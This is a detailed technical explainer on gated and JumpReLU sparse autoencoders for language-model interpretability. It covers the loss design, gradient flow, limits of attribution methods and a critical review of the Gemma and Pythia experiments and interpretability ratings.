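Erichson, Yao and Mahoney introduced the name JumpReLU in *JumpReLU* (2019). They wanted to make image classifiers harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to the input, so they replaced the ReLUs in trained networks with a function that suppresses positive signals below a threshold. They chose the threshold without retraining the networks. A higher threshold made the networks more robust but less accurate on normal images.

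### Is the second bias necessary?

In the comments on the announcement, Leo Gao asked whether the gated encoder still needed b_mag. Senthooran Rajamanoharan replied that it was unclear what value could naturally replace it. One candidate is exp(r_mag) · b_gate, but this makes θ zero and removes the jump. In the worked example, b_mag would become −1 and the outputs would fall from 1.5 and 2 to 0.5 and 1, matching the plain ReLU. Rajamanoharan expected the result to resemble a baseline SAE with rescaled activations, and probably to do worse than one with both a rescaling and a shift. Gao agreed that the shift would help.

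Another candidate is zero, the value in the worked example. Zero keeps the jump and fixes the point from which the latent's strength is measured. Konda and colleagues had argued for zero because units that are active together should be able to reproduce any combination of their directions exactly, and non-zero biases shift the result away from that combination. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, they also found that an autoencoder trained with biases gave better features for classification if they dropped the biases afterwards.

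However, the bias is useful in an SAE because it can correct for overlap between features. If overlapping features add 0.3 on average to a latent's projection when its own feature is present, a latent with b_mag = 0 would overestimate the feature by 0.3 on average. Setting b_mag = −0.3 would correct this. The problem does not appear in the toy case because its projections average zero when the feature is absent and the target is the projection itself.

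Later designs have kept both a bias and a threshold for each latent, including the encoder in *Jumping Ahead* and, according to *PSF-Med* (2026), the SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. This is weak evidence that the bias is necessary, since it adds only one number per latent and there is little to gain by removing it.

### What the jump costs

A more flexible encoder might find patterns that the language model cannot use. Bricken and colleagues had the same worry about classical dictionary learning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the models they study contain nothing like a step function. They saw no sign of overfitting on held-out data or in manual interpretability checks, but acknowledge that neither test shows whether the latents correspond to causes in the model's computation.

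The jump also causes trouble for methods that estimate causal effects from derivatives. Researchers can measure a latent's effect by setting it to zero, running the model again and measuring the change in some output. Doing this for every latent is slow, so they often use approximations. Attribution patching multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to the activation by the change in the activation. Integrated gradients first averages the derivative over many points between the activation's original value and zero. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Sam Marks and colleagues, uses these approximations to trace a model's behaviour through SAE latents.

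The second method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a function F, an input x and a reference input x′, the contribution of entry i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

One of its attractions is completeness, meaning that the contributions of all entries add up to F(x) − F(x′). But the proof assumes that F is continuous everywhere, which is true of networks built from ReLUs and sigmoids but not of networks containing a JumpReLU.

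Suppose the projection of the latent from the worked example rises from 0 to 2, so that its output also rises from 0 to 2. The derivative of the output is 0 while the projection is below 1, and 1 while it is above. The average derivative is 1/2, and multiplying it by the projection's change of 2 gives a contribution of 1. The other half of the rise comes from the jump at 1, which the method misses. In general, the method misses an amount θ whenever a path crosses a latent's threshold.

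Marks at first doubted that this was a problem. In a comment on the announcement, he suggested that integrated gradients would work if enough intermediate points lay close to the jump on both sides. Nanda replied that the method can't detect the jump because it uses only derivatives. A ReLU with a threshold of 1 has the same derivatives as the JumpReLU everywhere except at the threshold, and a contribution of 1 is correct for that ReLU. Adding more points therefore can't help, and Marks agreed.

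Nanda suspected, without having worked through the mathematics, that attribution patching fails too. In this example, whether it fails depends on where one takes the derivative. At p = 2 the derivative is 1, and multiplying it by 2, the change in p, gives the right answer. At p = 0 the derivative is 0, so the estimate is 0. The success at p = 2 is partly luck, because if the comparison were with p = 0.9 instead of 0, the output would still change by 2 but the estimate would be 1.1.

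The jump is in the encoder, between the activation vector and the latent, so it causes a problem when a change has to pass through an encoder. This happens, for example, when researchers estimate how a latent in one layer affects latents in a later one. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which follows the method of Marks and colleagues, avoids the problem because it averages derivatives over values of the latent's own activation, and moving that activation directly to zero doesn't cross the latent's threshold.

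Researchers can avoid the problem by making the change and rerunning the model. *PSF-Med*, a study of why medical vision-language models change their answers when someone rephrases a question, does this with JumpReLU SAEs. It measures how much one latent's activation differs between the two phrasings, subtracts that amount of the latent's decoder direction from the activation vector, and checks whether the model's output moves back towards its original answer. This needs a separate run for each latent, but it measures the whole effect, including any jumps.

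## How can the gate be trained when a step function gives no gradient?

The step function at the end of the gate path is flat on both sides of zero, so no gradient passes through it to the parameters before it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by giving the gate its own reconstruction task, used only during training.

### Why simpler losses fail

The natural first attempt keeps the baseline loss but applies the penalty only to the gate's output:

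‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖₂² + λ‖f_gate(x)‖₁

Every entry of f_gate(x) is 0 or 1, so its L1 norm is the number of open gates. This is the ideal quantity to penalize, because each open gate adds λ to the loss no matter how strongly its latent fires. But neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term gives b_gate a gradient, so the gate's bias would keep its starting value. W_gate would not change either if the encoder matrices were separate. If they share directions, the reconstruction error still trains W_gate through the magnitude path, but nothing in the loss trains the latents to be sparse.

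Gated sparse autoencoders apply the sparsity penalty to the gate's pre-activations after a ReLU, as λ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁, which gives the penalty a usable gradient. The penalty alone is not enough to train the gate, because its gradient with respect to a latent's b_gate is λ times the share of inputs on which that latent's gate is open, which is never negative. If no other term acts on b_gate, training keeps lowering it until the gate is closed on every input.

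Sam Marks commented on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that he would have expected the loss to include only the main reconstruction term and the sparsity penalty. Rohin Shah replied that the gate would then learn only from the penalty, and the obvious way to minimise the penalty is to have no active latents.

Marks had guessed at a different failure, in which the pre-activations become extremely small but stay barely positive wherever a latent is useful. This would be a flaw in the loss itself, whereas Shah's answer is about where gradient descent would go. Multiplying W_gate and b_gate by 0.01 leaves every gate as it was, and adding ln 100 to r_mag restores the magnitudes, so the reconstruction is unchanged but the penalty falls by 99%. Even if a training method could get past the step function, minimizing this loss would therefore not push the latents to be sparse.

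### The three-term loss

The loss that works adds a second reconstruction:

L_gated(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖₂² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖₂²

The loss has three terms. The first is the error in reconstructing the input from the encoder's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. The third, the auxiliary loss, is the squared error when the decoder reconstructs the input from that positive part alone, without the magnitude path.

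The auxiliary loss counteracts the penalty by raising a latent's pre-activation when the input contains more of the latent's decoder direction than the auxiliary reconstruction does. It also removes the loophole that Marks's guess exposed. Because the decoder columns have length one, pre-activations a hundred times too small would reconstruct x badly.

For a single latent whose direction is already right, and an input of strength g along it, the penalty and the auxiliary loss sum to (g − π)² + λπ when the pre-activation π is positive. This is the baseline loss from the one-latent example, which is smallest at π = g − λ/2. With λ = 1, a gate bias of −0.5 turns strengths of 0.4, 1 and 10 into pre-activations of −0.1, 0.5 and 9.5. These values are shrunk as usual, but the step function keeps only their signs. The magnitude path can then supply the correct strengths, giving outputs of 0, 1 and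 10.

The frozen decoder, x̂_frozen, has the same weights as the real decoder at every training step. "Frozen" means only that the auxiliary loss treats those weights as constants, so its gradient passes through them to the gate without changing them. Programmers usually implement this with a stop-gradient operation instead of copying the weights.

The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder to protect the dictionary. This loss decodes activations that the penalty has shrunk, so if it could adjust W_dec, it would fit the directions to those shrunken values. With the frozen copy, only the main reconstruction loss trains W_dec. Unfreezing the decoder made reconstructions worse in the team's tests. The penalty still affects the dictionary indirectly, because it influences which gates are open, and each input trains only the columns of its active latents.

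### Which term trains which parameter

With shared directions, the gradients flow as follows.

| Parameter | Main reconstruction | L1 penalty | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate (shared directions) | Yes, through the magnitude path | Yes | Yes |
| b_gate | No | Yes | Yes |
| r_mag | Yes | No | No |
| b_mag | Yes | No | No |
| W_dec | Yes | No | No, because of the frozen copy |
| b_dec | Yes | Yes, through the centred input | Yes, through the centred input |

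The main reconstruction term also trains W_gate, although the formula for the loss makes W_gate look as if it belonged only to the gate. The separation is therefore incomplete. The penalty affects the magnitude path, and the main reconstruction term changes the directions that the gate uses, without any gradient for how this affects which gates open. Only b_gate can adjust the gate without changing the magnitudes.

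Since b_gate learns only from the penalty and the auxiliary loss, it settles where their gradients cancel. There, averaged over the inputs that open a latent's gate, the auxiliary reconstruction falls short of the input by λ/2 along that latent's decoder direction, even when decoder directions overlap. The gate path therefore has the same kind of shrinkage as a baseline SAE. The design works by keeping the shrunken values out of the final output.

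The parameter r_mag can compensate when the penalty shortens a row, but not when it changes the row's direction. Suppose a latent represents feature A, which often occurs with a perpendicular feature B, and the penalty has tilted the latent's row from A to A − 0.2B. An input with A at strength 3 and no B then gives a projection of 3, while one with A at 3 and B at 2 gives 2.6. No setting of r_mag and b_mag makes both outputs 3. The row itself has to turn back, and the main reconstruction term competes with the other two terms in setting its direction.

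### The decoder bias

The pseudo-code in the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives the L1 penalty another path, through the encoder's centred input x − b_dec. The pseudo-code blocks the auxiliary gradient to b_dec only where the decoder adds b_dec back, so both the L1 penalty and the auxiliary loss still train b_dec through the centred input. According to the paper's text, however, the frozen copy keeps the auxiliary gradient away from b_dec altogether. On its own, the penalty would move b_dec towards the encoder rows of latents that are often active, because this lowers their pre-activations.

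This path should matter only until b_gate has converged. Adding a vector v to b_dec changes the gate's pre-activations in the same way as adding −W_gate v to b_gate. Once b_gate has converged, the combined gradient of the penalty and the auxiliary loss on b_gate averages zero, so their combined gradient on b_dec does too.

The same reasoning shows why a gated SAE should have no overall shrinkage. Write e = x − x̂ for the error of the main reconstruction and d_i for the decoder direction of latent i. If training has converged, the average gradient of every parameter is zero, which has three consequences:

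1. The gradients of b_mag and r_mag come only from the main reconstruction. Setting both to zero gives E[f̃_i(x) (d_i · e)] = 0 for every latent.
2. The gradients that reach b_dec through the centred input cancel, for the reason just given, which leaves E[e] = 0.
3. The reconstruction x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of the terms f̃_i(x) d_i, so E[x̂ · e] = 0. This means that E‖x̂‖² = E[x̂ · x], and γ = 1.

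For a baseline SAE, the same steps give E[x̂ · e] = (λ/2) E‖f(x)‖₁. This is positive whenever any latents fire, so γ is below 1. The difference does not depend on the gate choosing the right latents or on the shared directions being correct, so a gated SAE could reach γ = 1 even with a poor dictionary.

### Does the auxiliary loss train the gate for the wrong task?

Shah's explanation resolved most of Marks's confusion, but Marks was still a little dissatisfied. The gate only needs to determine which latents should be active, yet the auxiliary loss trains its pre-activations to reconstruct x. That reconstruction isn't especially useful in itself, because the finished SAE uses only the signs of the pre-activations. Marks had earlier called the auxiliary loss "pretty unprincipled".

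Senthooran Rajamanoharan replied that L1-penalised reconstruction seemed good enough at teaching a standard SAE's encoder which features are present, even though it also shrinks their activations. The team had reused this task, which had a track record, with good results. He accepted that there might be better auxiliary tasks or completely different losses. Three months later, the team introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which replace the auxiliary task with an approximate gradient for the threshold.

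Marks also suggested two ways to understand the loss. The first is to imagine replacing the step function with a ReLU. The gate path would then be a baseline encoder, and the penalty and auxiliary loss together would be the baseline loss, apart from the frozen decoder. On this view, the new term is the main reconstruction loss, which trains the magnitudes. The second, which he credited to Jannik Brinkmann, is to add the usual losses for a baseline SAE and a gated SAE. The gated SAE's sparsity penalty drops out because the step function gives it no gradient, leaving the three terms of the actual loss.

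If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the substitute task can train the gate to make the same decisions as the best rule under a fixed penalty of c per active latent. That rule keeps a latent when g² is greater than c, and the gate opens when g is greater than λ/2, so the two match when λ = 2√c. They can disagree when directions overlap. In the earlier example with two perpendicular features, the L1 penalty favoured a pair of latents that included the diagonal over an equally sparse and exact pair aligned with the features. If a dictionary contains all three directions, the auxiliary loss and the L1 penalty give the gate the same preference. Marks's objection is therefore fair, but it concerns which latents the gate selects, and the damage is no worse in kind than in a baseline SAE.

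Shah mentioned that a smooth gate, such as a sigmoid, would make the first loss trainable without an auxiliary task. But it would also bring back the problem of scale. A gate value of 0.01 with a magnitude a hundred times larger gives the same output as a fully open gate, for about 1% of the penalty. A sigmoid also never reaches exactly zero, so no latent would be completely off.

The commenter jacob_drori wanted to replace the step function with a learned factor for each latent. He kept the auxiliary loss and its frozen decoder, and believed his loss was otherwise the same as the team's.

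The gradients differ, though, because without the step function the main reconstruction also trains the encoder's bias. A single bias again has to help determine both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Suppose a latent has two equally common strengths, 1 and 10, and the encoder outputs 0.5 and 9.5. The best rescaling factor is about 1.055, which corrects the strong activation to 10.02 but leaves the weak one at 0.53. Shah argued that the encoder should take only one bit per latent from the penalised path. Shah also pointed out that Drori's version was less expressive than the team's own repair of a baseline SAE, which could shift activations as well as rescale them and still did worse than a gated SAE.

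### Training cost and settings

A baseline SAE multiplies by two large matrices for each input, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The gated loss adds a third multiplication of the same size, because the auxiliary reconstruction requires a second pass through the decoder. This is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a 50% increase in compute per training update. Total training time usually rises much less, since a lot of it is spent running the language model to generate activation vectors or reading saved ones from disk. The auxiliary reconstruction is used only in training, so it adds no compute when the finished SAE is run.

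The team trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. They set β₂ to 0.999 and β₁ to 0, which turns off the averaging of the gradient itself (momentum) and helped slightly. They tuned the learning rate, 0.0003, using a baseline SAE on a one-layer model and used it for every gated SAE, so the gated design had no advantage from learning-rate tuning.

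Each update used 4,096 activation vectors. Runs lasted 300,000 updates (about 1.2 billion vectors) on the one-layer model and Gemma-7B, and 400,000 updates (about 1.6 billion) on Pythia-2.8B. Progress generally levelled off after just over a billion vectors, far fewer than the 20 billion that Bricken and colleagues had used. The vectors came from a shuffled buffer of a million, so that a batch would not consist of neighbouring tokens from the same text. Shuffling was important for Pythia, where each text was 2,048 tokens long.

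The published values of λ are on a different scale from the formula above because the team's code divides the squared error by n, the number of entries in x. For the residual stream of Gemma-7B, where n is 3,072, a listed coefficient of 0.0005 corresponds to λ ≈ 1.5 in the formula. The baseline runs on Gemma and Pythia also divided the error by the average length of x, so their coefficients are on a third scale.

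Gated SAEs also needed resampling, because the auxiliary loss can't revive a dead latent. If a gate is closed on every input, its rectified pre-activation is always zero, so the auxiliary loss gives it no gradient either.

The original loss gives the auxiliary term a weight of 1, but some later designs make the weight adjustable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which allows latents to be negative as well as positive, gives the term its own coefficient. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) sets the weight to 1/32. Both keep the decoder frozen in this term.

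The weight has a large effect on sparsity. With a weight of α, the one-latent minimum moves from g − λ/2 to g − λ/(2α), so at α = 1/32 the gate opens only when g exceeds 16λ. Keeping the original threshold would require dividing λ by 32 too. In this simple case, that would leave the best gate unchanged while giving the main reconstruction more influence over the shared directions.

### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

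In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a second version of the gated SAE with a different penalty:

λ Σ_i ReLU(π_gate(x))_i ‖d_i‖₂

The sparsity penalty now weights each pre-activation by the length of its decoder column, as researchers at Anthropic had proposed for ordinary SAEs. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns no longer lowers the penalty, so the columns no longer need to have length one. The auxiliary loss also no longer freezes the decoder.

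| Setting | First gated SAEs | Norm-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | Fixed at length 1 | Free, starting at length 0.1 |
| Decoder in the auxiliary loss | Frozen | Trainable |
| Resampling | Yes | No |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| Vectors per update | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Training data | 1.2 to 1.6 billion tokens | 8 billion tokens |

On Gemma 2 9B, the two losses gave similar trade-offs between sparsity and fidelity, but the norm-weighted loss avoided dead latents without resampling. The original loss left about 40% of the latents at layer 20 dead even with resampling. Rajamanoharan wrote in a forum comment that the change might slightly reduce performance, but might be worthwhile because it simplifies the procedure to ordinary neural network training.

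It is less clear why fewer latents die. The team initialized every SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder, and raised λ gradually over the first 10,000 updates for both gated versions, so neither practice explains the difference. Starting with short decoder columns may help. Because the encoder rows also start at a tenth of the usual length, the weighted penalty is about a hundredth as large at first, which could give latents time to find a useful direction. This would fit Anthropic's suggestion that the L1 penalty suppresses latents too early.

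The decoder has to be trainable in both the penalty and the auxiliary loss, or frozen in both. Rajamanoharan reported that these two options performed about equally well, and that both were clearly better than freezing the decoder in only one.

The gradients on column length suggest why. If only the penalty can change a decoder column, it keeps shortening the column. The main reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this for long, because r_mag and b_mag can make up for the lost length. If only the auxiliary loss can change the column, it keeps lengthening the column to compensate for shrinkage. In either case the length has no stable value. Training the decoder through both the penalty and the auxiliary loss lets the two effects balance, and freezing it in both removes them.

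Leaving the decoder trainable gives up some of the separation that motivated the original loss, because penalised activations now help to train the dictionary. It performed about as well as freezing the decoder, which suggests that freezing is not essential under the new penalty, even though unfreezing hurt performance under the old one.

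## What did the tests on Gemma-7B, Pythia-2.8B and a one-layer model show?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with the baseline SAE, the standard design in early 2024, on three language models. At many sites, the gated SAEs needed only about half as many active latents as the baseline for the same loss recovered. The tests did not include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, which the same group compared with gated SAEs in July 2024.

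### The set-up

The smallest model was GELU-1L, a transformer with a single layer. Its SAEs reconstructed the activations of the MLP's neurons, which made this the closest match to the 2023 experiment of Bricken and colleagues. The other two models were Pythia-2.8B and the base version of Gemma-7B, which has had no chat training. The team chose layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28 of Pythia and layers 6, 13, 20 and 27 of Gemma, and trained SAEs at three sites in each layer:

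- the residual stream, after the MLP has added its output
- the output of the MLP
- the output of the attention sublayer, just before its final matrix multiplication

This gave 27 sites on the two larger models. At each site, the team trained several SAEs of each type with different values of λ and tested them on more than a million held-out tokens. The published tables list 54 runs of each type on Pythia and 88 of each type on Gemma. The GELU-1L results appear only as plots.

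Gated SAEs need more compute to train, so the team gave the baselines 50% more latents to compensate. Most gated SAEs had 131,072 latents and most baselines had 196,608. On Pythia's residual stream, where early runs had lost many latents, the usual numbers were 32,768 for gated SAEs and 49,152 for baselines.

The appendix on training details swaps these widths in both the preprint and the conference version. The tables list the baselines as wider, and Neel Nanda gave the same widths in the comments on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. If the gated SAEs had been wider, the comparison would have been unfair to the baseline. Nanda also mentioned that two of his co-authors had turned a blog post into the paper in two weeks, rerunning every experiment, which may explain the error.

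The plots have no error bars because repeating every run would have taken too much computing time. Training one SAE took between about 7 hours (GELU-1L) and 47 hours (layer 27 of Gemma). The tables include a few repeated settings, which give a rough idea of the noise. Three gated runs on Gemma's layer 20 residual stream with the same λ had L0s of 28.0, 28.5 and 29.3, and recovered 98.53%, 98.58% and 98.62% of the loss. A baseline with an L0 of 27.8 recovered 97.15%, so the difference between the designs is much larger than the spread among the three gated runs.

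### About half as many active latents

The pairs below, taken from the tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, match a baseline SAE with a gated SAE at the same site and with nearly equal loss recovered, so that their L0 can be compared. In every pair, at least 88% of each SAE's latents were live, meaning that they had fired within the last million tokens. Each cell gives the baseline first and the gated SAE second.

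| Site | L0 | Loss recovered | γ | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual stream | 27.8 / 12.3 | 97.15% / 97.14% | 0.879 / 0.997 | 88% / 97% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP output | 56.8 / 24.4 | 87.23% / 87.81% | 0.894 / 1.004 | 97% / 100% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention output | 32.6 / 14.8 | 85.95% / 85.85% | 0.802 / 1.003 | 95% / 92% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 6, attention output | 54.6 / 16.4 | 85.42% / 85.54% | 0.846 / 1.014 | 100% / 95% |
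| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | 29.0 / 16.1 | 72.83% / 72.62% | 0.923 / 1.007 | 100% / 97% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 12, MLP output | 16.2 / 8.2 | 71.94% / 72.10% | 0.883 / 1.002 | 99% / 95% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, attention output | 62.1 / 24.7 | 90.96% / 90.94% | 0.930 / 1.007 | 97% / 91% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, residual stream | 28.1 / 16.2 | 98.67% / 98.83% | 0.974 / 1.001 | 97% / 99% |

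In these pairs, the gated SAE uses 30% to 58% as many active latents as the baseline. "About half" is a fair summary, although the saving varies by site.

Comparing SAEs with the same L0 can make the gated SAE's advantage look smaller. On Pythia's layer 16 MLP output, a baseline with an L0 of 22.0 recovers 70.73% of the loss and a gated SAE with an L0 of 21.9 recovers 75.12%. Splicing in the gated SAE raises the language model's loss by 0.0100, only about 15% less than the baseline's 0.0117. Both frontiers are nearly flat here, so a baseline needs a much higher L0 to gain those few percentage points. On Gemma's layer 20 residual stream, the advantage is large on both measures. With an L0 of about 28, the baseline raises Gemma's loss by 0.49 and the gated SAE raises it by 0.25.

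Measuring against zero ablation makes both designs look better than they are. The two SAEs in the table's first row score 97%, but each raises Gemma's loss from 2.54 to 3.03, which increases its perplexity by more than 60%.

On GELU-1L, the gated frontier lies above the baseline's across the plotted range, which extends to an L0 of about 100. At high L0, loss recovered approaches 100% for both designs and the gap closes. On Pythia, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a Pareto improvement at all 15 sites, and a gated run had the highest loss recovered at each.

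### Measured shrinkage

Once a gated SAE has converged, its loss should give a relative reconstruction bias γ of 1, meaning its reconstructions need no overall rescaling. Every gated SAE in the Pythia tables has a γ between 0.985 and 1.012, at all five layers and all three sites.

The baselines shrink their reconstructions by an amount that depends on the site. On Pythia, γ ranges from 0.75 to 0.93 for attention outputs (excluding one run whose latents almost never fired), from 0.88 to 0.99 for MLP outputs, and from 0.92 to 1.02 for the residual stream.

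Shrinkage also gets worse as λ rises and the SAE becomes sparser, as the one-latent example predicts. For baseline SAEs on Gemma's layer 20 attention output, γ falls from 0.878 at an L0 of 97.3 to 0.802 at 32.6 and 0.715 at 10.8. The best single rescaling would make the reconstructions from the sparsest of these baselines 40% larger. Gated SAEs at the same site have a γ of 1.009 at an L0 of 39.7 and 1.014 at 9.0.

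A few runs on Gemma have a γ far above 1, so their reconstructions are too large. One baseline on the layer 20 residual stream has a γ of 2.179, with only 9% of its latents live. One gated SAE on the layer 6 residual stream has a γ of 2.56, with a very low λ and an L0 of 284.5. An L1 penalty makes reconstructions too small, so it can't explain these values, which more likely come from a problem in training.

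### Sites that do not fit the pattern

The main text of the conference paper describes gated SAEs as a Pareto improvement "at all sites tested", but its appendix reports that on Gemma they outperform baselines at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites. The appendix does not name the exception, which appears from the tables to be the MLP output at layer 27. A baseline with an L0 of 20.5 recovers 95.05% of the loss there, while a gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovers 94.14%. With slightly more active latents, the gated SAEs are ahead again, recovering 96.01% at an L0 of 23.1.

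This exception is weak evidence against the gated design because almost all the latents at this site are dead, so none of the SAEs there is a good example of its design. The baseline has about 3,400 live latents (1.7% of its total), and the gated SAE has about 7,600 (5.8%). The other five baselines at this site have between roughly 1,100 and 1,900 live latents, fewer than the 3,072 entries in the vectors they reconstruct, so they are no longer wide dictionaries.

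Two more sites are irregular among the attention outputs, which the appendix's claim leaves out. At layer 13, gated SAEs recover 76.64% of the loss at an L0 of 13.2, 63.78% at 28.1, and 82.86% at 95.1. Adding active latents should not make a reconstruction worse, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such reversals to the difficulty of training SAEs. The drop of almost 13 percentage points is also small in absolute terms. Setting this attention output to zero raises Gemma's loss by only 0.014, so the drop amounts to 0.0018 in the loss.

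At layer 27, loss recovered exceeds 100% for every SAE of either type. Two baselines score about 121% even though their L0 rounds to 0.0, which means they output little more than the constant b_dec. Replacing the attention output with a constant lowered Gemma's loss from 2.54 to 2.43. The team traced this to their use of text that differed from Gemma's pretraining data. On that text, replacing the attention output with its mean improved Gemma's predictions.

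The best baseline at this site scores 127%, while the gated SAEs score between 100% and 106%. A perfect reconstruction would score exactly 100%, so a higher score here doesn't mean greater fidelity. The site can't be used to rank the two designs.

The tables list negative L0 values for four gated runs on Gemma, as low as −851.3. L0 is the average number of active latents and can't be negative, so these must be recording or calculation errors. All four runs used the lowest λ listed for their site, where SAEs are densest, so the errors don't affect the comparisons at low L0.

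### Were the baselines trained well enough?

The baseline SAEs were 50% wider than the gated ones, to match the most extra compute that a gated update needs. This favoured the baseline, because 50% is an upper limit and wider SAEs usually reconstruct better. On GELU-1L, the team also trained baselines of the same width as the gated SAEs, and the gap between the two was larger.

The learning rates are harder to defend. Every gated SAE used 0.0003, the rate tuned for the GELU-1L baseline, but the baselines on Pythia and Gemma used 0.001 or 0.00075. Arthur Conmy wrote in a comment on the announcement by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that the team had not searched further because they had seen no noticeable difference between the frontiers at 0.001 and 0.00075. They did not report trying 0.0003 for the Pythia and Gemma baselines.

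The difference in learning rates is real. The team linked the higher rates to dividing the baseline's squared error by the average length of x, but this rescaling should not matter on its own. It is equivalent to multiplying λ by that length and then dividing the whole loss by it. Adam almost cancels out any constant factor in the loss, which leaves a different scale for λ, and the team was trying many values of λ anyway.

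Some of the baselines trained badly. For example, two baselines on Gemma's layer 13 MLP output have the same λ but different learning rates. The one trained at 0.001 has an L0 of 11.3, 73% live latents and 51% loss recovered. The one trained at 0.00075 has an L0 of 1.4, 10% live latents and 33% loss recovered.

Dead latents were the most common sign of trouble. In the tables, only 3 of the 74 gated Gemma runs outside layer 27 have fewer than half of their latents live, compared with 26 of the 73 baselines. Conmy's remark that Gemma SAEs outside that layer "didn't have much feature death at all" therefore fits the gated runs but not the baselines.

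The problem is worst on the layer 6 residual stream, where between 5% and 39% of latents are live in the nine baselines, compared with over 90% in ten of the 15 gated runs. The best of these baselines recovers 97.90% of the loss with an L0 of 25.4, and a gated SAE recovers 97.83% with an L0 of 4.3. The gated SAE uses about a sixth as many active latents, but the comparison is uneven because it has about 128,000 live latents and the baseline has about 76,000, even though the baseline was meant to be wider.

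The choice of λ may have contributed. On the residual streams of layers 13 and 20, every baseline with λ of at least 0.00007 kept more than 92% of its latents live, and every baseline with λ of 0.00003 or less ended with under 36%. All nine baselines at layer 6 used a λ of 0.00003 or less. A higher value might not have kept more latents live there, since the best λ can differ between layers, and the published runs do not include one.

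Other unusually large gaps have the same weakness. On Gemma's layer 27 residual stream, a gated SAE with an L0 of 25.9 recovers 85% and a baseline with an L0 of 27.6 recovers 47%, but fewer than 2% of that baseline's latents are live. On the layer 20 MLP output, a baseline needs an L0 of 321.1 to recover 90.30% and a gated SAE needs only 46.6, but 43% of that baseline's latents are dead.

Gated SAEs may be easier to train and may lose fewer latents, which would be useful in itself. But the two designs used different learning rates, so these runs can't separate that benefit from the effect of poorly chosen baseline settings.

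The main result does not depend on the failed runs, since the baselines in all eight pairs in the table have mostly live latents. A comparison on Pythia's layer 16 attention output also shows that a shortage of live latents can't explain the whole gap. One baseline there has 196,608 latents, about 137,000 of them live, and recovers 72.07% at an L0 of 20.8. A gated SAE from the narrower runs has only 32,768 latents, about 30,000 of them live, but recovers 81.80% at the same L0.

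The L0 measure may also make the comparison unfair, because it counts a latent that barely fires as much as one that fires strongly. Baseline SAEs have many weak activations because a ReLU has no separate threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing these activations from a trained baseline might be an easy way to narrow the gap. Doing so would lower the baseline's L0 with little effect on the reconstruction. They did not report such a test, so some of the gated SAE's reduction in active latents may come from discarding activations that contributed little.

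The results also cover only three model families. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect the improvement to extend to others, since the design assumes nothing specific about a model's architecture, but they say this is not certain.

### Are the latents as easy to interpret?

An SAE could improve its reconstructions by learning latents that make less sense to people. To check for this, the team asked people to rate individual latents from both designs.

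Five people rated latents from Pythia and seven rated those from Gemma. All were either authors on the paper or colleagues with experience interpreting SAE latents. Each rater assessed one baseline latent and one gated latent for every combination of layer and site, except for one Gemma rater, who assessed two of each. This gave 150 latents from Pythia and 192 from Gemma.

The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE, site or layer they came from. The one exception was Gemma's attention outputs, which the team had to present separately because of a software problem, so raters knew the site for those. For each latent, a dashboard displayed:

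- a histogram of its activations
- the tokens that it makes the language model more or less likely to predict
- passages of text on which it fires at different strengths

The raters looked for an explanation of the latent's behaviour, especially on the examples where it fired most strongly, and wrote down any they found. They then judged whether the latent was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

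The team scored these answers 2, 1 and 0, and paired each gated latent with a baseline latent from the same model, layer and site that the same person had rated. Pairing removes the effect of some raters being stricter than others, which mattered because scores differed between raters (p = 0.01). The difference between gated and baseline latents did not vary detectably between raters (p = 0.71).

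| Pairs compared | Mean advantage of gated latents | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 171 pairs | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

The p-values come from a one-sided test of whether gated latents score higher. An advantage of 0.13 would mean that gated latents scored 13 points more in total per 100 pairs, where a change from "no" to "maybe" is one point. A caption in the conference paper labels the overall interval 95%, but the main text and the preprint both give 90%. Neither model shows a clear difference by itself, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

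Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two kinds of latents are similarly interpretable. The overall interval makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but the study is too small to establish that gated latents are better on average. The researchers' announcement was a little more optimistic. It described gated latents as "comparably or more interpretable" with an increase of 0% to 13%, which is the same interval divided by the scale's maximum of 2.

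The result for MLP outputs is stronger. Correcting for the three sites tested would raise its p-value to about 0.009, which is still significant. A separate test found that the advantage of gated latents differed between sites, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). However, the MLP result is based on 57 pairs, and the paper gives no reason to have expected an advantage at this site and not the others, so the result needs to be replicated.

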